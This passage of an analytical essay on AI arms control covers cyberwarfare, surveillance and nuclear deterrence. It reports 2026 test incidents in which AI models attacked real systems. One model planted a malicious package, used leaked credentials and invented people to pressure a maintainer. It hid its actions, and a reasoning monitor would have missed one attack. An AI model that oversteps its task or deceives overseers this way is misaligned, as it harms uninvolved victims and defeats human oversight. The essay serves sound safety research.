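The speed of these attacks could leave less time to sort out a mistake. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre expected cyberwarfare to adopt AI faster and more dangerously than other kinds of fighting, because software does not have to wait for trucks, fuel or ammunition. So far, people have had to rewrite a malicious program whenever defenders learn to block it. Scharre worries about programs that could adapt by themselves. Such a program could cause another NotPetya, and its makers would be even less likely to predict where it would spread.

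Governments also keep some of the software flaws they find secret so that their own hackers can use them. Hospitals and banks often run the same software as a government's rivals, so a secret flaw leaves them exposed too, including those in the government's own country. Valeriano and Jensen want the United States to disclose more flaws, even if this means giving up some attacks. AI could make hoarding less worthwhile, since others would find the same flaw sooner. But it could also make a crisis less stable, because a government that expects the enemy to repair a flaw within days has a reason to use it now. A country whose missiles might not survive an attack faces similar pressure to launch them first.

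Secret tools can leak, too. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. A month later North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The makers of NotPetya used the same tool in June. AI capabilities can spread in a similar way through open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. If they roughly keep up, criminals could have models about as good at hacking as today's best within about a year.

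### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can also use the same AI to find flaws and fix them, and they have been doing so rapidly. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

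Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The two reports may be compatible, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and were not using the newly discovered ones. Good basic security would therefore have stopped many of the attacks, but many organizations lack it.

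Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software can detect immediately whether a break-in worked and try again if it failed. A defender often cannot tell whether a protective step has worked, and a faulty one can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so someone has to take the time to weigh each step. Chismon's agency is building AI defenses for government networks, but he says that nobody should rely on them yet.

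Finding a flaw protects only those who install the fix. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it by then. A published fix also helps attackers identify the flaw. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to turn that fix into an attack, the hospital is protected in time, but if AI cuts their time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days, however quickly the software company wrote the fix.

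Armed forces can also be slow to fix flaws. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems in development, often with fairly simple tools. Weapons stay in service for decades, and engineers can't always take a warship or a warning radar offline to change its software.

Defenders may do better in the long run if AI tools can remove flaws from important software faster than programmers add new ones. So far, the evidence points to faster repairs, more AI-assisted attacks and no catastrophe, which is too little to tell whether attackers or defenders will benefit more over the years a treaty would have to last. A strict limit on training would give hospitals, utilities and armies time to strengthen their defenses against existing hacking models, but it would also delay better tools for finding and fixing the remaining flaws.

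## Surveillance: repression at home and exposed nuclear forces abroad

Cameras, satellites and underwater microphones can collect a great deal of information without anyone breaking into a network. AI makes these sensors far more useful because software can search more recordings than any staff could review. Police can use it to follow a protester through a city, and a navy can use it to follow a submarine through an ocean. Tracking protesters threatens a government's own citizens but rarely gives another country a reason to fight. Tracking submarines might harm nobody for years and then make nuclear war more likely during a crisis.

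### Watching a population with fewer people

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and many more informants. They were expensive, and any of them could leak a secret or refuse an order. Facial recognition replaces much of this labor. Software turns a face on camera into a list of numbers, compares it with the faces on file and gives an officer a name. Police can then find out who attended a protest without following anyone. People who know this may stay at home, so the system can deter protest even if it leads to few arrests.

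The best evidence that AI surveillance works comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies, such as the police, and makers of facial-recognition software. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

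Local police bought more of this software in the quarter after unrest in their district. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A third factor, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so the economists repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere in China on the same day. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. The estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

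It is harder to tell whether the software reduces unrest, because police buy it where unrest is common. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings more protest had a smaller effect in districts where police already had more software. One standard deviation more software cut that effect by about a quarter. Software and cameras together cut it by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought did not reduce the effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

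The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost nothing to about half. Districts with more software may also differ in ways the study did not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. But they found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the software and that more of the new recruits worked at desks, as one would expect if software were replacing people.

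The contracts helped the companies too. Within two years of its first contract from a district with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and was three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest.

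These purchases coincided with less fair elections, but the cameras may not be the cause, since a ruler who is tightening control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Among the hundred largest economies, mature democracies bought more often than other countries, averaging about 18 purchases each, compared with between eight and nine for autocracies and weak democracies. Like drones, surveillance technology began to spread without any treaty on general AI, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind the buyers.

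### Whether a watched society could recover

Supporters of channeling argue that people can recover from the harms of narrow AI, but a police state that nobody could overthrow would be an exception. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one might arise. Heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies could build an AI workforce that was "singularly loyal" to one person, perhaps secretly, and put it in charge of armies of robots and drones. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check. In autumn 1989, the Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition, but the security forces did not shoot when crowds filled the streets of Leipzig.

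Other limits on a dictator's rule might also weaken. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, and changes in society among the things that have ended past regimes. They argue that general AI could protect an institution against such disruption for a very long time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" if one state gained a monopoly on power. If they are right, such a regime could be about as hard to reverse as a loss of control, although people would still be alive and a later ruler might relent.

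Most of this danger comes from general agents, which the proposals would ban. A facial-recognition program can identify a conspirator, but it cannot run a ministry, command an army or carry out a dead ruler's wishes. The ban would therefore block the most likely route to permanent dictatorship as well as to loss of control. One commenter on the coup paper also argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily keep people around to check it. An attempt to seize power could therefore lead to loss of control. *AI 2040: Plan A* would allow general agents, so it would have to rely on its other safeguards, such as spreading AI across many companies and countries.

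Even a strict ban leaves a gap, because surveillance and autonomous weapons would both be permitted and could reinforce each other. A ruler could use cameras to find the opposition and autonomous weapons to replace some of the soldiers who might refuse to fire on it. The ruler would still need technicians, officers and tax collectors, but fewer loyal people than any previous dictator. Older general models would also remain useful for reading and summarizing everyone's messages. Anthropic refused such work when the Pentagon wanted no limits on domestic mass surveillance, but not every company would.

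There are good reasons to doubt that such rule would last forever. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, describes an "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a government's records contain few examples of dissent for software to learn from. An earlier summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data. The software was less accurate where repression had been greater, and its accuracy fell most in crises, when people say what they really believe. More data did not easily solve the problem, although posts from freer countries helped. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade censors, and that foreign posts are an imperfect substitute for domestic ones.

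Anyone who tries to predict disloyalty must also choose between flagging more innocent people and missing more real opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma." In a hypothetical city of 10 million people with 1,000 serious organizers, a sensitive system might flag 90 percent of the organizers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 900 organizers along with about 100,000 innocent people, many of whom would now have a grievance. A stricter setting that flagged 60 percent of organizers and 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag only about 10,000 innocent people but miss 400 organizers.

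These objections are stronger for censorship and prediction than for facial recognition, because people can't change their faces the way they can change their words, and an officer can check a doubtful match. A regime that rules by fear also may not mind arresting the wrong people. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, mostly without AI. Narrow surveillance would probably make dictatorships last longer without making them permanent. That is a lesser danger than loss of control, though people could spend their whole lives under such a regime.

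### Why a second-strike force has to hide

A government can protect its nuclear weapons by burying them under concrete or hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that technology is defeating both methods. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they wrote that states had become much better at counterforce, meaning attacks meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber attributes the change to more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing.

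Accuracy matters most against missiles in underground silos, whose locations are known. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), calculates that two American warheads had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. Of 300 silos attacked this way, about 63 would have survived in 1985 and about 12 would survive now. In the past, attackers could not aim a third warhead at the same silo, because the first explosions might destroy it before it arrived. Press thinks better accuracy has largely removed this problem. If each warhead's chance is independent of the others, a third warhead per silo would leave about two of the 300 intact.

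That makes hidden weapons more important. Press points out that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. The difficulty of finding a missile truck or a submarine depends on how fast it moves and how often someone looks. A truck that drives at 60 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 360 kilometers six hours after a satellite last saw it, an area of about 400,000 square kilometers, larger than Germany. If another sensor looks after ten minutes, the area is only about 300 square kilometers. Roads and terrain narrow the search further.

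Drones, undersea robots and ground sensors increasingly allow continuous observation instead of snapshots, and some satellites carry radar that can track moving vehicles. The remaining difficulty is picking out a few missile launchers among huge numbers of ordinary trucks, or a submarine's faint sound in a noisy sea. This is a task for narrow AI, and Press writes that militaries already use AI to search for mobile missiles. He also expects fairly mature quantum sensors, including some for underwater use, in roughly a decade. Better missile defenses add to the worry because, although they could not stop a full attack, they might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

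The case is weakest for American submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking the submarines had become vulnerable. This objection is serious because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But the United States leads in many of the relevant technologies, so other countries have more reason than it does to fear that progress in sensing will endanger their forces.

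### A transparent ocean

Hendrycks and colleagues include a "transparent ocean," in which navies can locate every missile submarine, among the breakthroughs that might undo nuclear deterrence, but they do not estimate how likely it is. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a more detailed example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 navies would have a century's worth of new methods. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

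This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and research on hiding submarines would presumably speed up as well. But a navy can update its sonar analysis software in days, whereas a new submarine takes years to build and serves for decades. Even if research on detection and hiding advanced equally fast, navies hunting submarines might be able to use the results sooner.

The example also depends on general AI. Pruet and colleagues are writing about systems that can do broad intellectual work, and speeding up a whole science tenfold would need something like that. A treaty that stopped the general race would probably prevent such a leap, making the ocean less likely to become transparent suddenly. Both sides could still work toward that more slowly, since even the strict MIRI draft would let a navy train a small model to recognize submarines without telling anyone.

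### Fearon's case for countermeasures

James Fearon thinks an attempt to find and destroy a country's nuclear forces would fail even with superintelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that such an attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and that the attacker could neither rehearse it nor reliably calculate the odds. The defender could build decoys, move weapons at random, keep bombers in the air or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon also relays a colleague's suggestion that submarines could retreat to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could follow.

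A rough calculation supports him. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 mobile missiles and a 90 percent chance of destroying each of four submarines, its chance of destroying them all would be about 5 percent. But this assumes that the outcomes are independent. A new method that exposed one submarine might expose them all, which is why a transparent ocean would be much worse than ordinary progress in tracking. If that happened, Fearon's other methods of delivery would matter more.

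Some of those methods are alarming. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in orbit or even inside the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses could not stop. Such weapons might restore deterrence, but they would be harder to guard and control, and finding one near a city could start a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that racing to restore deterrence could bring new dangers.

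Fearon and Press therefore disagree less than they seem to. Fearon shows that an attacker could hardly ever be confident of complete success. Press worries that better odds may tempt a country to strike during a war, and that fear of such a strike leads its rival to build more weapons and keep them on alert. Fearon doubts that any leader would calmly plan a first strike, but thinks mutual fear in a crisis could lead to one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe. Countermeasures may enable a second-strike force to survive without convincing its owner that it is safe, and crisis stability requires both survival and confidence.

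### Monitoring that verifies and warns

The satellites that endanger mobile missiles also make treaties possible. Both SALT I agreements relied on them, and forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The START treaty of 1991 also let either side ask the other to bring its mobile missiles into the open, where satellites could count them. The launchers could then drive away and hide again. An occasional count is enough to enforce a limit on numbers, but an attacker needs to know where every launcher is at the moment of the attack.

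Monitoring an AI treaty would mean finding large data centers and checking what they do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centers to keep rivals from sabotaging each other's projects out of fear. Satellites can do only part of this. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether computers were doing authorized or forbidden work. Inspectors or monitoring devices would have to go inside. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that such checks would expose military and economic secrets because civilian and military AI are so closely connected. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on watermarks or distinct hardware to make military systems recognizable. This might help keep the permitted fields separate from civilian AI, though a government that wanted to cheat could leave the marks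 off.

Better sensors can also prevent a war by mistake. A second, independent source of information would have made Petrov's decision in 1983 much easier. If two warning systems each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. The benefit shrinks if the same reflection of sunlight can trigger both, or if engineers trained both on the same data. Warning also helps only if leaders use the extra time to check the alarm instead of handing the response to a machine.

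### Which uses belong in a safer field

Surveillance is too broad a category to permit or forbid as a whole under the tests of a safer field for AI rivalry. The most important of these tests are the gain from striking first, the ease of spread and reversibility.

| Use | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting missiles and locating data centers | Passes | Supports treaties without showing where every weapon is at a given moment |
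| Early warning of attack | Passes if people judge the alarms | Gives leaders more time and a second source of information |
| Facial recognition and monitoring of messages | Passes between rivals, fails at home | Offers no first strike, but spreads widely and can prolong repression |
| Continuous tracking of mobile missiles | Fails | Raises the gain from striking first |
| Locating missile submarines | Fails most seriously | Threatens the weapons that survive when all others are lost |

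These distinctions would be difficult to write into a treaty, because a satellite that counts launchers once a month can also help to track them, and outsiders cannot see how quickly its owner analyzes the pictures. Negotiators would do better to limit visible things. For instance, they could set aside areas of ocean for each side's missile submarines and keep the other side's hunting ships and aircraft out. Small undersea robots would be much harder to exclude, so the arrangement would offer less protection as navies came to rely on these robots.

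## Whether competition in permitted fields stays narrow

Channeling assumes that states can race in drones, cyber tools and sensors for years without speeding up the race toward general agents. This assumption could fail for technical, political or institutional reasons. The best tool for a permitted job could turn out to be a general agent. Fear and mistrust from the permitted race could weaken support for a ban on general AI. The secrecy and urgency of military programs could also spread to all AI work. No ban on general AI exists, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would erode. But in 2026 the American military reportedly used a general model in a war, and several companies' general models attacked real targets during cyber tests.

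### When the best narrow tool is a general agent

Besides finding a flaw in a program, an intruder breaking into a network may have to read manuals, write software, open accounts under false names and persuade somebody to click a link. In one 2026 test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant a malicious program in PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an account, which a program that could only search code for flaws could not have opened. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model looked for a free number, tried and failed to get money for a paid one, and finally found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

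Military planning may also favor broad systems. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, discuss "traps," moves that look good until someone thinks far enough ahead. If a change of supply routes looks attractive for seven decisions and fails at the eighth, a planner that looks six decisions ahead will make the change, while a rival that looks ten ahead can set it up as bait. A small gain in foresight could therefore bring a sudden advantage, and neither side would want to fall behind. A plan for a whole campaign must also account for fuel, weather, law, allies and the enemy's habits, which would be hard for a narrow system.

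According to the same paper, the boundary between specialized and general AI is "increasingly blurring as specialized functions yield to more general systems." It adds that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, a state that pushed for a model better at hacking would also get one better at science and strategy, whether or not it wanted those abilities. OpenAI sells general models and gains if customers believe this, but the cyber results also support the claim, since the models that beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network were general ones.

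The Pentagon is buying on that basis. In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also planned to give leading models to all three million of its military and civilian staff. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention a plan to run Grok, a general model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified networks. One of the memo's seven priority projects, Agent Network, would develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War has since announced the project's start in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

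Militaries have also used general-purpose models in war. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that Claude was used in the Iran campaign for tasks including planning strikes and simulating battles. Claude reportedly also played a key part in the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

This is good evidence that armies will use general models when they can get them, but weaker evidence that they need them. Claude was already part of the Pentagon's targeting software, so commanders may have used it because it was available. The reports also don't compare it with a specialized model doing the same work.

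### Speed, secrecy and the break with Anthropic

The January memo describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It does not define alignment. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the word as AI researchers do, he was telling his department to accept more of the risk that a ban on general AI would try to prevent.

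The memo requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and it puts some projects in classified annexes. Hegseth told staff that "speed dominates," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo requires managers to report every month on how fast they deploy systems, but not on how often those systems fail.

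It also requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use." Anthropic rejected that term and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that cut the company off from military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The department had six months to remove Claude from its systems, and according to accounts Hiebert cites, American forces relied on Claude in Iran hours after the designation.

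The two sides' disagreement on weapons was mainly about timing. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading models are too unreliable to run them. He offered to help improve them.

OpenAI's agreement also has limits, including a rule against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company said it would enforce this rule by keeping its models in data centers and off the weapons. Critics found that unconvincing because a model in a data center can do most of the target selection before a drone flies the last stretch alone, and OpenAI's filters could not confirm that a person had reviewed a strike. The agreement also requires human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires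 it.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* goes further, arguing that the memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That is probably an overstatement, because the requirement is in a separate directive that the memo never mentions. But the memo does order officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo, so they could weaken the requirement later.

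Within the military, the institutional route looks real. One company's conditions constrained the Pentagon only for the few hours it took to find another supplier. Hiebert quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom." There is less evidence that the same urgency has taken over civilian work. The 30-day rule gives companies a commercial reason to hurry, but Anthropic kept its conditions even though it lost the Pentagon's business. When it found in July that its models might have reached the internet during tests, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

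### How mistrust could end a ban

The political route starts with the secrecy of military programs. If China built an unusually good cyber tool, American officials would wonder whether it contained a forbidden general agent, and Chinese officials would wonder the same about American tools. A bad accident would then help the people in each government who never wanted a ban.

There is already plenty of mistrust. The Pentagon memo uses the phrase "AI arms race." According to Hiebert, a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests found prototypes of AI for piloting unmanned vehicles, tracking ships, responding to cyberattacks and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participants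 signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

On the other hand, the two governments opened their AI dialogue in September 2026, and in November their leaders reportedly agreed to keep people involved in major military actions. Both steps came during an intense military competition, but neither required either government to give up a weapon, so they are only mild evidence that a ban could survive the rivalry.

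A small yearly risk of collapse would be enough to ruin a long agreement. In the earlier illustration, a treaty protected against loss of control only if its chance of lasting was better than one in four. Over twenty years, that means a yearly chance of collapse below about 6.7 percent. If elections, wars and disputes over inspections already contributed 4 percentage points, scares from the permitted race could add less than 3 more before the ban stopped helping.

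### Models that attacked real targets

Cyber tests in 2026 provided the most direct evidence on spillover. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, and a later search found a fourth. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open.

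The PyPI attack was the most worrying. Mythos 5 got its malicious package into the registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, it worked out that the company was real and continued. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the company was not part of the exercise. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

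Google had a similar problem in May, when Gemini guessed or found passwords during a test and entered three real companies' systems. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, and that Google did not consider the incident to be misalignment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

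The UK institute's case was different because its staff had deliberately left internet access on to see what the models could do. They had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

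Anthropic judged the incidents involving its models more harshly as it learned more. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned, because they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It still considered the problem limited, since the models had stuck to their assigned exercise, worked alone and hidden nothing.

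The British case fits that description less well. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

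### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its targets as simulated, so an obvious defense was that it had made an honest mistake. Researchers tested this by restarting the model partway through a recorded run, changing what it knew, and watching what it did next. During these tests, other software imitated the internet, so nobody was at risk.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers then replayed the run with stronger signs of reality added just before the model committed to the attack. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the added signs, but it went ahead about 45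 percent of the time in both cases.

Plain statements worked better. When the output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after it had taken three more steps.

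*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work on the British case. On long tasks a model condenses its work into notes, and the researchers rewrote these to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample even with all 16, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

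The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they might be tempted to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
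| Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring, since it was mostly held back by the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful in a real network, since it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The rates also depend heavily on the design of the test. In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

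### Misconduct inside a permitted field

Cyber offense is one of the fields that channeling would leave open, and tests like the institute's are probably the closest public equivalent of what a military cyber command does in secret. While doing permitted work, the models acted against their users' intentions, and some continued after clear signs that they should stop. This was not loss of control, because investigators found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task and the British staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm. But if a military AI agent made the same mistake with a hospital or a power company in a rival country, the rival might not believe it was a mistake.

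Secrecy would make such conduct harder to catch. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions, and the public knows about them because the company chose to publish, which a cyber command would have strong reasons not to do. Automated supervision may miss such conduct too. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The tools that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

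However, all the models in these incidents were general-purpose. The incidents show that a general-purpose agent brings its own dangers to whatever narrow job it does, but they don't suggest that a program for guiding a drone would invent false identities or look for money. Much therefore depends on whether a treaty can keep general-purpose agents out of the permitted fields.

### Why the fields might stay separate

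There are good physical reasons to expect weapons to use small models. A drone that loses its radio link has to rely on the computer it carries. According to Transformer, drones like those flying in Ukraine often use a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, to identify targets in a split second.

By a rough estimate, such a model is far from the frontier. Suppose the onboard computer can do ten billion operations a second and has to examine ten images a second, which leaves a billion operations for each image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image. Thirty passes through ten million images would therefore take about 10^18 operations, a ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin in the MIRI draft. Armies could compete in software like this for decades without training anything close to a general agent.

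Command posts and cyber units are the harder case, because they can use data centers. Supporters of channeling can argue that a limit on training would still constrain them, because it applies to everyone. The Pentagon doesn't build its own frontier models. Under the January memo, it relies on private companies for them and on the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into American AI. If those companies could no longer train larger models, the armed forces would have none to deploy 30 days later. Hegseth's complaint about working with models that are "months or years old" would also matter much less if the rival's models were just as old. On this view, advances mostly spread from civilian AI to the military, so a ban on training larger models would prevent that spillover.

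That argument is weaker for existing models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which a limit on new training would not cover. A treaty would have to ban their use in military networks, or its parties would have to accept the kind of conduct seen in the tests.

It also matters whether AI abilities rise together. Pruet and colleagues describe another possibility, "spiky" AI with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. If engineers could build a superb hacking system that was poor at everything else, states could compete in it without getting closer to superintelligence. So far, though, the most impressive hacking has come from general models.

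Supporters also argue that a defense ministry that would block a ban on all military AI might accept one that left it drones, sensors and simulators. The 1963 test ban is a partial precedent, since it left the superpowers free to keep developing warheads through underground tests. Under a similar ban on AI, the Pentagon could probably use narrower tools to continue four of the memo's seven projects in some form, including new ways of fighting with AI and better combat simulation. The other three clearly depend on general models or agents: Agent Network, the plan to give every employee access to leading models, and a project like Agent Network for office work. Nothing in the memo suggests that the Pentagon would give up its agents in return for keeping the other projects, and it would probably want China to give up its own agents first.

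Accidents might even strengthen a ban. Anthropic cites its incidents as one reason to support a coordinated and verifiable slowdown in frontier AI, and a government frightened by its own cyber agents could draw the same conclusion. If a rival's agents were what frightened it, though, it might want better agents of its own.

### Observations that would tell the two cases apart

Some of this disagreement is open to testing, and part of the testing could begin before any treaty.

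| Question | Sign that the fields stay separate | Sign of spillover |
|---|---|---|
| How good are specialized cyber and planning models trained below a treaty's limit? | They come close to the best general agents | They fall far behind, and armies ask for exemptions |
| Do AI abilities improve together? | Cyber skill rises without similar gains in science or strategy | Each better hacker is also a better researcher |
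| Do narrow models overstep their instructions? | Rarely, even when they are highly skilled | About as often as general agents of equal skill |
| What do armies put in command posts? | Small models with one task each | The newest general agents |
| Who can examine military systems? | Independent testers with clearance, who can delay deployment | Nobody outside the program |
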